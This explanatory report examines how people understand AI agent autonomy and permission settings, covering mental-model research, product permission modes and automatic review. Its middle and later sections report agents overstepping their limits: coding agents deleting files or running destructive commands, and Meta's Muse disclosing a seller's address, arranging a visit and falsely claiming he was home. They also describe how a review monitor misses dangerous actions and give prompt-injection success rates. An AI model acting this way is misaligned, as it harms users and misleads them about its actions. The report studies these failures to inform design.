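# How people understand settings that let AI software act without approval

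## Autonomy settings and mental models

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a person in other programs or services, such as sending a message, moving a meeting or making a purchase. Agents for the general public increasingly come with an autonomy setting, a control over which actions they may take without asking the user first. Users have to form some belief about what the setting does, and that belief may be wrong.

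A user gives an AI assistant access to her email, calendar and payment card, and asks it to arrange dinner with her friend Sam on Friday. The assistant reads Sam's messages, looks for a free evening hour, writes an invitation, books a restaurant and pays the deposit. Before it pays, it may show her an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or deny that one payment. The prompt may also offer "always allow", which grants a standing permission for later actions of the same kind. Depending on the product, "the same kind" could mean payments to this restaurant, to any restaurant or to anyone. If the assistant cancels her dental appointment to make room for the dinner, it goes beyond the task she gave it, which is called overreach.

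Approval prompts are one way to decide what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with people who have no professional software background, lists two others in common use: automatic review of actions by an AI model, and reusable rules that the user writes in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey that also examined five commercial agents, found that these agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users cannot always control the guardrails.

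In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue that users need an accurate mental model of how an agent will behave, because without one they may rely on it for things it cannot do. The possible harms they mention are ordinary ones, such as an agent spending its user's money in unintended ways or leaking a card number while shopping, or overwriting family photos while running code.

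### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a system works, used to predict what it will do. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, defines it more strictly, as enough knowledge of a system to try out actions mentally before choosing one. People also memorize sequences of steps and learn methods for reaching a goal, but neither is a mental model under this definition, because neither includes any idea of how the software produces its results. A user who has learned that tapping "allow" gets an AI assistant to book dinner knows a sequence. She has a mental model once she can work out what the assistant would do next week if she tapped "always allow" today, even if she turns out to be wrong.

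Designers also have a model of the system, which the cognitive scientist Donald Norman called the Design Model in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). He called the user's conception the User's Model. The user never sees the Design Model and has to build her own from what Norman called the System Image, which is the product as she meets it, with its knobs, displays, error messages and manual. In a later essay, *Design as Communication*, he wrote that people make up explanations for what they experience, and that these explanations are apt to be wrong where information is missing. So the designer of the dinner assistant may know exactly what "always allow" covers, while the user has only those two words on a button to go on. Consistent with this account, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they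 can see.

Users can also form the wrong model because of how a product's controls are designed. In a later book, *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) used the broader term "conceptual model" for any explanation, usually a highly simplified one, of how something works; a mental model is a conceptual model in somebody's head. His example is a refrigerator he used to own, which had two compartments and two controls. The controls were labeled "freezer" and "refrigerator", which suggests that each set the temperature of its own compartment. But the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so changing either control affected both compartments. Following the manual meant waiting 24 hours after every adjustment, which made it very hard to learn how the controls worked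 by trial and error. Norman was convinced that he had worked out the correct model, but he still could not set the temperatures accurately because nothing on the refrigerator showed which control did which job.

Trust differs from a mental model, which is a person's understanding of what an agent will do under a given setting. Trust is the person's willingness to rely on the agent to do that well. Two people can agree that a setting lets an agent pay without asking, yet one will switch it on and the other would never consider it.

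They may also differ in how much they want the agent to do for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 scenarios in nine domains of life and found that preferences varied a good deal across domains. People who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, while those who worried about losing personal fulfillment wanted less. In open-ended answers, participants favored having the AI do much of the work while the person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. But even someone who firmly prefers this can be wrong about which setting provides it. For example, a person who wants the final decision on every payment may choose a setting that she mistakenly believes gives her that control.

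### The thermostat study

Home heating is a well-documented case of people using a simple control based on a wrong theory. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about managing energy and another 12 people about comfort and thermostats. He compared their answers with hourly thermostat settings recorded automatically in 26 New Jersey townhouses, and identified two theories of heat control.

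In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but not hotter. In the valve theory, a higher setting makes more heat flow, as with a gas burner or a water faucet. Engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right and the valve theory wrong.

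In a cold house, someone who holds the feedback theory turns the dial to the temperature she wants and waits, since turning it further would not warm the house any faster. Someone who holds the valve theory turns it well past that point to get a lot of heat quickly, then turns it down later. The feedback theory also implies that the thermostat keeps the temperature steady by itself, while the valve theory implies that the person has to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out, and so has reason to adjust the dial again and again. The New Jersey records contain both patterns. In one house the setting changed mostly around waking, midday and evening. In another, somebody adjusted the dial at least hourly whenever people were likely to be awake, over a range from 61 to 85 °F. However, Kempton could not interview those households, and he acknowledged that the second pattern might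 come from a family quarrel over the temperature.

His fullest account of the valve theory came from a man he calls Bill, who compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. Bill said he didn't know how thermostats worked, but then described a complete theory, with rules for using it. He also said that he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold, because cranking it up felt sinful to him. When he did this, he behaved like someone who held the feedback theory. It is similarly hard to infer users' beliefs from how they set up agents, because a user who leaves every approval prompt on may understand the alternatives well or may never have thought about them.

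Kempton estimated, from small samples, that roughly 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of the 12 people in the focused interviews gave the theory in full, and at least three more gave it in part. He also cites a study of 38 Welsh homes, in which 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would heat a cold house faster, and a survey of 43 students in Massachusetts, where between 24% and 46% would have turned it past the temperature they wanted. Later British work, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, again found distinct and inaccurate models of heating systems. The feedback theory was recognizable in what people described, but the other theories were ambiguous. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed 47 flats for 12 months and found that about a quarter of households rarely or never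 adjusted their radiators.

The valve theory survives partly because it is a useful guide to setting a thermostat. It leads people to turn the heat up in colder weather, which is right in many houses because the outlying rooms do get colder. It also leads people who come into a cold house to set the dial high at first. The furnace works no faster, but clothes, skin and walls are still cold when the air reaches the normal temperature, so some extra heat does make people comfortable sooner. The theory also correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that reheating the house in the morning would use up the saving. However, the valve theory also leads people to make needless adjustments and to waste some fuel when they forget to turn the dial back down. Kempton concluded that a theory useful for designing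 thermostats is not necessarily a good one for using them.

People can rely on a wrong model for years if it leads them to roughly the right actions in the situations that come up. But it won't prepare them for a situation where the correct model would lead to a different action. A thermostat's single dial doesn't show the rule behind it, which is to run the furnace until the room reaches the set temperature. An autonomy setting can hide much more. A choice between "less" and "more" autonomy looks like a valve, but the software may apply separate rules to sending, paying and deleting, with exceptions to each. A user who thinks of the setting as a valve would do fine through weeks of calendar changes and then be surprised by a payment, which may be harder to reverse than an overheated room.

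### Five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role

There is a more careful vocabulary for "more" and "less". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by what is left for the user to do. Applied to the dinner with Sam, the levels look like this:

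| Level and user's role | What the assistant does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, for instance by drafting the invitation | Plans the evening and decides every step |
| 2. Collaborator | Proposes a plan and does its share, such as comparing restaurants | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over any step |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks her along the way about food and times | Answers, pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
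| 4. Approver | Picks the restaurant and the time; turns to her only for a missing password, an obstacle or a sign-off on the deposit | Approves or refuses; may specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log; can shut everything off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a program that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The tools an agent has are separate from both. Users can easily confuse giving an assistant more tools with giving it more autonomy. Connecting a payment card widens the range of things the assistant can do, while changing the autonomy setting changes how often it involves the user.

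An autonomy level describes the software's design, and a user can be wrong about which level she has. Someone with a level 4 assistant may think it is level 3 and expect it to ask which restaurant she likes, when it will only ask her to confirm the one it has chosen. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels would not detect her error, because it measures the least user involvement an agent needs to complete its tasks. Even a user who knows the level cannot be sure which actions will require her approval. A level 4 agent seeks approval for "consequential" actions, and Feng and colleagues concede that it may be hard for an agent to determine reliably which actions those are. She may consider an email to her boss consequential, while the software may treat it as routine.

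### What a user's model has to answer

To predict what an agent will do under a given setting, a user needs answers to five questions. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) includes examples of experienced people getting each one wrong. It reconstructs 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. In only three episodes had the person correctly understood the control that failed. In 17, the control existed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the person noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan selected well-documented incidents, so these counts don't show how often such problems occur. Most of the people involved were developers, and Yan hypothesizes that ordinary consumers would find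 the same problems harder.

1. Which actions does the setting cover, and for how long? One person kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. It edited them by another route, and a corrupted file ended up in the backups.

2. Who checks an action before it happens: the user, a second AI model that decides in her place (automatic review), a fixed rule, or nobody? Some Codex users had granted full access and turned approval requests off, and a hidden policy attached to each task still blocked deletions they had explicitly authorized.

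3. Which mode is on now? A mode is a state in which the same input has a different result than in another state. A "demo mode" for screen sharing disabled one user's project permissions for three days, while the tool's own diagnostic reported no problem.

4. Do limits stated in words bind the agent? A Gemini CLI user asked it, in a hasty and somewhat ambiguous sentence, to leave recent files alone and show what it meant to delete before deleting it. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A written instruction is text that a model reads and may or may not follow, whereas program code enforces a sandbox rule.

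5. Can the user stop the agent, or undo what it has done? Another Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. It stopped editing, and then, to reverse its changes, ran a destructive command without checking whether the user had unsaved work.

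## What the settings in current products do

When the assistant arranging dinner with Sam is about to pay the restaurant's deposit, its settings determine whether the payment is first checked by the user, by fixed rules, by automatic review or not at all. With fixed rules, ordinary program code compares the payment with a list of allowed and forbidden actions, so the same action always gets the same result. A mode called "dontAsk" in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software developers, works roughly this way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it runs the tools that the user approved beforehand and refuses almost everything it would otherwise ask about. Automatic review is less predictable and may judge two similar payments differently.

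Most products mix these arrangements. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while they worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules for it. The paper reported that no product trusted an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That no longer describes the market well. Anthropic released a preview of automatic review for developers on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and in October it said that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans (update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

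### A test of five agents

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, the computer scientists Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner tested five products in late May and early June 2026. These were the Claude chatbot; Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks; ChatGPT in ordinary chat mode; ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a web browser on a remote computer; and the desktop version of OpenAI's Codex. They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account and, where the product allowed it, gave it access to a Gmail account or a folder of files. They asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated them under every available setting, and then withdrew the access to check whether the agent had lost it. No other users took part, so the results don't show what people believe about the products.

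The Claude chatbot offered three options for each thing it could do in Gmail: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created a draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for creating drafts. The browser's log showed that the request was sent marked as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner thought automatic review was operating without the user's knowledge, but they could not inspect the software to confirm this. They got the same result on at least three occasions in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The user could turn this behavior off only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool. Their example is fairly harmless, since a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it, but the menu didn't indicate that drafts were an exception.

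Michael and Roesner found no control in Claude Cowork for withdrawing permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when the user reopened them, even though an on-screen message suggested that it would end with the task. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently withdraw the permission only through the computer's own privacy controls, where these existed, or by uninstalling the app.

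In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve anything in advance. In agent mode, the remote browser had no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking. A user who had learned from chat mode that ChatGPT always asks would be wrong about agent mode.

Codex had a switch for automatic review, which was off by default. The switch covered every tool in the session, so a user could not let the second model review file edits while deciding about email herself.

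Hidden checks can also make an agent do less than its user permits. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a common attack on AI systems, and ChatGPT refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. They argue that such checks reduce users' actual control, while frequent approval prompts make users seem to be in charge.

In an earlier survey, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang analyzed 18 commercial web agents. They found a gap between the authorization a user gives while interacting with an agent and the broader authorization the system puts into effect. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Zhang and Wang also found permissions that were too coarse and options for revoking them that were deceptive or missing.

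For example, a user may connect an email account so that Claude can look for Sam's messages. But signing in gives the connection full permissions, as the developer Arne Hartherz pointed out in *Claude*, a short guide to giving Claude read-only access. The user has to narrow the permissions afterwards in a separate menu.

The gap can also leave an agent with less freedom than the user selected. On business accounts, Claude Cowork by default ignores a saved "always allow" choice for tools that can change data, and asks again in each task. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that employees cannot override this because the organization controls the setting. Claude Code also suspends a developer's broadest "allow" rules while automatic review is on, and restores them when the developer changes mode.

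### Claude's settings since June

Anthropic has changed its products considerably since the test. Whether Claude asks before an action in Cowork now depends on which services the user has connected, which permission she has chosen for the tool, and which mode the task is in. A tool here is a single ability within a connected service, such as creating a calendar event. There are three modes, each with exceptions. Manual mode has Claude ask the user, Auto uses automatic review, and Skip lets Claude act without asking or having its actions reviewed.

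Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists what happens for each combination of permission and mode. If the calendar tool is set to "Needs approval", Claude asks the user for approval in Manual mode. In Auto mode it goes ahead unless the automatic review flags the action as risky, and in Skip mode it goes ahead with no check. A tool set to "Blocked" stays blocked in all three modes.

In Auto mode, a tool set to "Always allow" runs without asking the user and usually without automatic review too. A user who chooses this setting for her calendar, expecting automatic review to catch any mistakes, has therefore switched off that review for the calendar tool. Tools that the connector (the software linking Claude to the outside service) marks as destructive are an exception. If the assistant tries to cancel her dental appointment, any check may depend on how the connector's maker labeled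 the tool.

Anthropic is also gradually introducing a stricter permission called "Always ask". Claude is meant to ask before each use of a tool with this setting, even in Skip mode. The user's answer replaces the automatic review, so if she taps "Allow once" without reading, no second model checks the action. The permission covers only the tool she chose, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. If she later picks "Always allow" for the same tool, even on her phone, that choice replaces "Always ask". A scheduled task may wait for her answer or finish without using the tool, so she could come home to find the restaurant booked but the invitation not sent.

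The unrelated "Tool access" menu also has an "Auto" option, which controls only how Claude loads its connectors into a conversation, according to Anthropic's guide to connectors.

Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's web browser, has the same three modes. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Manual mode worked differently in two versions of the side panel as of August. In the older version, the user approved a plan that listed the websites Claude would visit, and Claude then worked on its own within that plan, except for sensitive steps. The newer version runs as a Cowork session and starts in Auto mode. A user who switches to Manual approves individual actions rather than a plan, and can also allow everything on a website. Even then, Claude is supposed to ask before downloading a file, granting an authorization or entering sensitive information into a page.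 Disclosing information can be as serious as spending money. For example, Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, in a case from The Guardian that Michael and Roesner cite.

Anthropic's descriptions conflict on whether Claude can pay the restaurant deposit. The permissions guide lists purchases among the actions that Claude in Chrome may never take, even with the user's permission. But Anthropic says in its announcement, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, that Claude asks before making a purchase. Users would expect either a refusal or a prompt, depending on which of the two they had read.

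The change in file access is less clear. Anthropic says that Claude can read and write only in folders the user has connected, and that it needs their explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. However, Anthropic's Cowork guide does not describe a way to disconnect a folder. Deleting an old task might remove the leftover permission that Michael and Roesner found, though Anthropic does not say that it does. The folder limit also does not apply to computer use, in which Claude operates the user's own computer, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely*. Cowork runs its code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but that does not limit what Claude can do with the email, documents and apps it can access.

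The table lists the main options. The Claude entries are based on Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 unless an entry gives a different date. The OpenAI entries describe the products as Michael and Roesner found them in June.

| Product and option | Who decides | What it covers | How long it lasts | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, "Always allow" | A fixed rule; in Auto mode, tools marked destructive still get a check | One tool or a group of tools in a connected service | Until the user changes it | Change it in the connector settings, or disconnect the service |
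| Claude, "Needs approval" | The user in Manual, a second model in Auto, nobody in Skip | One tool or a group of tools | Until the user changes it | Same |
| Claude, "Always ask" | The user, in every mode | One tool | Until the user changes it; a later "Always allow" overrides it | Same |
| Claude, "Blocked" | A fixed rule | One tool or a group of tools | Until the user changes it | Same |
| Claude Cowork, access to a folder (June 2026) | The user, once | Reading or deleting files in that folder | As long as the session stays in the history | No control in the app |
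| Claude in Chrome, "Allow this action" | The user | One action | Once | Nothing to revoke |
| Claude in Chrome, "Always allow actions on this site" | A fixed rule; the user for sensitive steps | One website | Until the user revokes it | Extension settings, under approved sites |
| ChatGPT chat mode, approval prompt | The user | One action | Once | Nothing to revoke |
| ChatGPT agent mode, no option | No user-set permission | Everything in the remote browser | Not applicable | Not applicable |
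| Codex, automatic review | A second model | All tools in the session | Until the user switches it off | The same switch |

### How automatic review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a fairly detailed account of automatic review in Claude Code. The consumer apps work on a similar principle, though the details may differ. Anthropic says that in the browser version, a separate check compares consequential actions, such as sending a message or submitting a form, with what the user originally asked for.

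In Claude Code, simple file reading and edits within the current project go ahead without review. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about the actions that pass flagged.

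The review checks whether the user authorized the action, which is stricter than checking whether the action would help with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer system. The agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The review should block this, because the user never identified that job and it might belong to someone else. By the same standard, asking an assistant to find a free evening for dinner would not authorize it to cancel a dental appointment.

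The second model sometimes blocks harmless actions and sometimes allows dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched the feature, it reported that the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The model also let through 17% of a set of real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, but this is a rough estimate based on about nine misses in 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called automatic review a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping approvals altogether, and "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. Careful checking may be uncommon, though. In a later trial that Anthropic reported in August, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that the automatic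 review blocked.

When an action is blocked, the agent normally continues the task by looking for a safer way to do it or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Cowork also does this after repeated blocks. A user in Auto mode may therefore suddenly start getting prompts even though the setting is still working. Some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them. For example, Claude Code's review should never allow private code or passwords to be sent to an outside destination, so a developer who wants to do this has to change modes or run the command personally.

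Automatic review also reduces privacy in a way that a user might not expect. When Claude operates a browser or the user's computer, the review can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of it.

Similarly named settings may protect users to different degrees. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a web page. With automatic review on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex. This difference is mostly due to the underlying models, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the review off. The effect of automatic review is clearer in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review. OpenAI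 released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test, so its current rate may be different.

### When "Needs approval" does not ask

A person who chose "Needs approval" in June and expected Claude to ask before creating a draft would have been mistaken. The mistake is hard to blame on misreading the menu, because "Needs approval" was the option between "Always allow" and "Blocked", and its obvious meaning was that Claude would ask first.

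Companies that explain Claude's permissions to their own customers interpret the middle option the same way. Rentman, whose software tracks equipment, projects and crew, calls it "Ask every time" on its help page and tells customers that Claude must pause and ask for their approval. Audiense's *Why am I constantly asked to grant permission*, which includes a screenshot from July 2025, calls it "Always ask". Anthropic may have changed the label since then, or Audiense may have used its own words.

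Claude's interpretation has some merit. The label does not specify when the user has to approve, and if she has just asked for a draft, a prompt asking whether to create one adds little. But she made the request before Claude had settled details such as which Sam to write to and what to tell him, and a prompt would let her check these. If the request counts as approval, the setting restrains Claude only when it does something she did not ask for. Some people might prefer that, but they would need a label that made this clear.

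Anthropic's documentation now makes clear that "Needs approval" does not guarantee a prompt in Auto mode. Someone who still expects a prompt after reading this is mistaken, but the expectation is reasonable for a user who has seen only the menu. In Norman's terms, that user's model fits the System Image, which does not fit the design. Hartherz evidently thought readers could misunderstand the setting, because he added a note that "Needs approval" implies permission in Auto mode.

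Users' mistake therefore comes mainly from the label. A study that marked "it will ask me" as a wrong answer would partly measure the wording of a menu, and teaching people more about AI would do little to improve their scores. Anthropic's "Always ask" option is much closer to what people reasonably took "Needs approval" to mean, but the older option is still beside it in the menu, so users now have to work out how the two differ.

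## What a permission covers and how long it lasts

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He was selling a small keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. Muse accepted an offer of 10, sent the buyer the address of Robb's building and arranged a pickup. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter. Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming. At 9:27 Muse wrote to the buyer from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", and at 9:38 the buyer gave up and left. Constantin's *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) reports that Muse told Robb about it late that night.

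This is the case mentioned earlier in which Muse gave out a user's address. Whether it had permission depends on exactly what Robb had allowed.

### What Robb switched on

Robb had entered the address himself as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options. When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time". He thought this let Muse answer Marketplace messages without asking him about each one. He thought it would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

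Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. It also describes a separate agent, Sentinel, which has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user "when needed". Neither passage mentions Marketplace messages, but a user who knew that Muse asks before sending an email could reasonably expect it to ask before telling a stranger on Marketplace where he lives.

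In Meta's first public reply, David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that Meta's investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was there. Singleton later said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". After going through the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. He also said that Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer.

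### The scope of a permission

A permission can limit what data an agent may use or disclose, what actions it may take, for what purpose, and for how long. The words "Allow Always" specify only the duration. Robb had to infer the other three limits from the rest of the prompt and from what he knew about the task.

| Line | Question for the user | What Robb expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
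| Data | Which information may the agent use or disclose? | His address would not go to everyone who made an offer | The reply template contained it |
| Action | What may the agent do? | Answer messages | Muse accepted an offer and arranged a visit |
| Purpose | For which task? | Dealing with inquiries about the keyboard | Muse tried to complete the sale |
| Period | Until when? | He was trying Muse out for a day | The option said "Always" |

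Purpose is probably the hardest of the four for software to enforce. A fixed rule can check which tool an agent is using, and sometimes which data. But the assistant arranging dinner with Sam might read his messages either to find a free evening or to guess what he earns. The tool and the data are the same in both cases, so a check would have to interpret what the user wanted.

An agent's abilities, its permissions, and the user's requests are three different things. An assistant connected to a user's calendar is able to cancel her dental appointment, and a standing permission for calendar changes may allow it to do so. Canceling the appointment would still be overreach if she had not asked for it.

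In another dispute about Muse, Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, said the agent had read his private messages without permission. Meta denied this. The developer Manton Reece tested the claim by adding code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's restricted "sandbox" for apps. As Reece reported in *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), macOS blocked his app from reading the message database unless the user had granted Full Disk Access. When he tried to go through another app that had this access, macOS asked the user to confirm. His test makes unauthorized access unlikely, but it can't show which permissions Aten had granted.

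### Two readings of the sale

One reading is that Muse exceeded its permission by treating Robb's agreement to automatic replies as consent to disclose an address. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, warns that an agent may do this, and may also treat such permission as authority to commit its user to meeting someone in person. Muse's explanation seems to support this reading. Muse told Robb that it had combined two separate things, the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so."

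An agent's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. In the dispute over Aten's messages, Muse explained what it had done, and Reece concluded that the explanation was a hallucination.

The other reading is that the permission was wider than Robb thought. Both readings were possible when Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* on September 28, because neither Robb's screenshots nor Singleton's first reply showed what the permission covered. For the address, later evidence favors the second reading. Meta reviewed its own product to reach its finding, but Robb's description of the template agrees with it, and he had no reason to help Meta.

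Published accounts give less detail about the price and the visit, and none identifies a separate control that Muse bypassed. In a chat, a seller can accept an offer, give an address and suggest a time by sending messages, so a permission to send Marketplace replies could cover all three. Because Robb had also supplied pickup times, Muse could fairly infer that he wanted a pickup at some point, but it had much less basis for inferring that he wanted to commit to one without knowing about it.

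Neither reading excuses the message that he was at home. Permission to send a reply does not make the reply true.

Singleton's "no breach" doesn't fully address Robb's concern, because Muse could have stayed within its permission settings and still have done something its user never knowingly agreed to. Robb has since partly blamed those settings and a prompt that a user could easily miss. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, he also told Muse to stop sharing the address, but Muse shared it again when he tested this with friends.

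### What people understood about phone permissions

Research on smartphones has found both of Robb's difficulties, a prompt that was easy to overlook and a scope that was hard to guess. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installing it, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. The survey asked three questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 3% of respondents answered all three correctly.

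Android later began asking for permissions while an app is running, which at least connects the request with something the user is doing. But each prompt covers a group of permissions. The "contacts" group, for instance, includes both reading the address book and changing it. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen and colleagues (2021) collected the real permission settings of 4,636 Android users, interviewed 20 people and surveyed 1,559. Only 6.1% could accurately work out what permission groups covered from the information the system provided.

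Under both designs, most users could not tell what a permission covered. The 3% and the 6.1% come from different tests, so they do not show that understanding doubled in nine years. These results matter for agents because both studies were of ordinary phone users, whereas much of the research on agent permissions is about developers. Showing the prompt at a better moment may make people notice it, but it doesn't tell them what the permission group contains.

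### Why context matters

A user can know exactly which data a permission covers and still object to how an app uses it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a disclosure violates their privacy when it breaks those norms. The developed theory describes a flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition under which the sender passes it on.

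Sellers on Facebook Marketplace routinely give buyers their address, and few people would call this a violation of privacy. The seller is both the sender and the person the information is about, the buyer is the recipient, and the information is a pickup location. The condition is that the seller has agreed to let this buyer come. Robb's case fit this pattern except for the condition, because he had not agreed to the visit. A setting that only allows or forbids sharing the address cannot express that condition.

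Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) applied Nissenbaum's idea to phones in *Android Permissions Remystified*. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android, which recorded apps using protected resources 27 million times over about a week. In about three-quarters of these cases, the app was not visible to the user. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% of participants said they would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. The sample was small, and participants may have wanted to block some requests that their apps needed to work. Still, they had chosen to install these apps and had nominally accepted the permissions. Many of their objections were to particular uses of a permission, and a single decision at installation could not block those uses while allowing the ones they welcomed.

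### How people decide what an agent may share

The most detailed evidence on sharing data with agents comes from Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded two for invalid responses. The sample came from a general online panel, not from developers specifically. Participants imagined training a future personal assistant. In each scenario, the assistant was carrying out a request, such as booking a flight, and asked to share certain data with the tools involved. Participants could tell it to always share the data, share it this time and ask again, refuse this time and ask again, or never share it.

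Each person made permission decisions in 20 scenarios, drawn from a pool of 65 questions across eight areas of life. In five of the 20, the assistant asked for data that the task did not need. The researchers had worked out beforehand which data each tool required, so they could count both unnecessary sharing and unnecessary refusals.

Participants' choices varied widely by area of life. They chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Even within travel planning, they gave permanent permission for calendar data 43.9% of the time but for cloud drive data only 17.8% of the time, because the drive held documents such as passport scans and visa records. A single setting for travel would not have allowed for this difference. Older participants gave fewer permanent permissions, and people who knew AI better or used it more were more willing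 to share.

Participants were far more likely to share too much than too little. Nobody made the appropriate choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7% did so at least nine times out of ten. They were careful with data they recognized as sensitive, and in about 46% of cases they withheld Social Security numbers that the task required. But they unnecessarily shared an obscure item, the name of a workspace in the chat program Slack, 88.9% of the time, and probably did not know what it was for.

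Before deciding on permissions, participants also had to select the data they thought the assistant needed. They shared an item about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and still shared it 37.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary.

The assistant's mistakes made people more cautious. In the scenarios without unnecessary data, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% in the scenarios with it. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%. Only a quarter of the scenarios contained mistakes, so people had fewer opportunities to choose either answer in them. This may explain some of the fall in permanent permissions, but it cannot explain the rise in permanent refusals.

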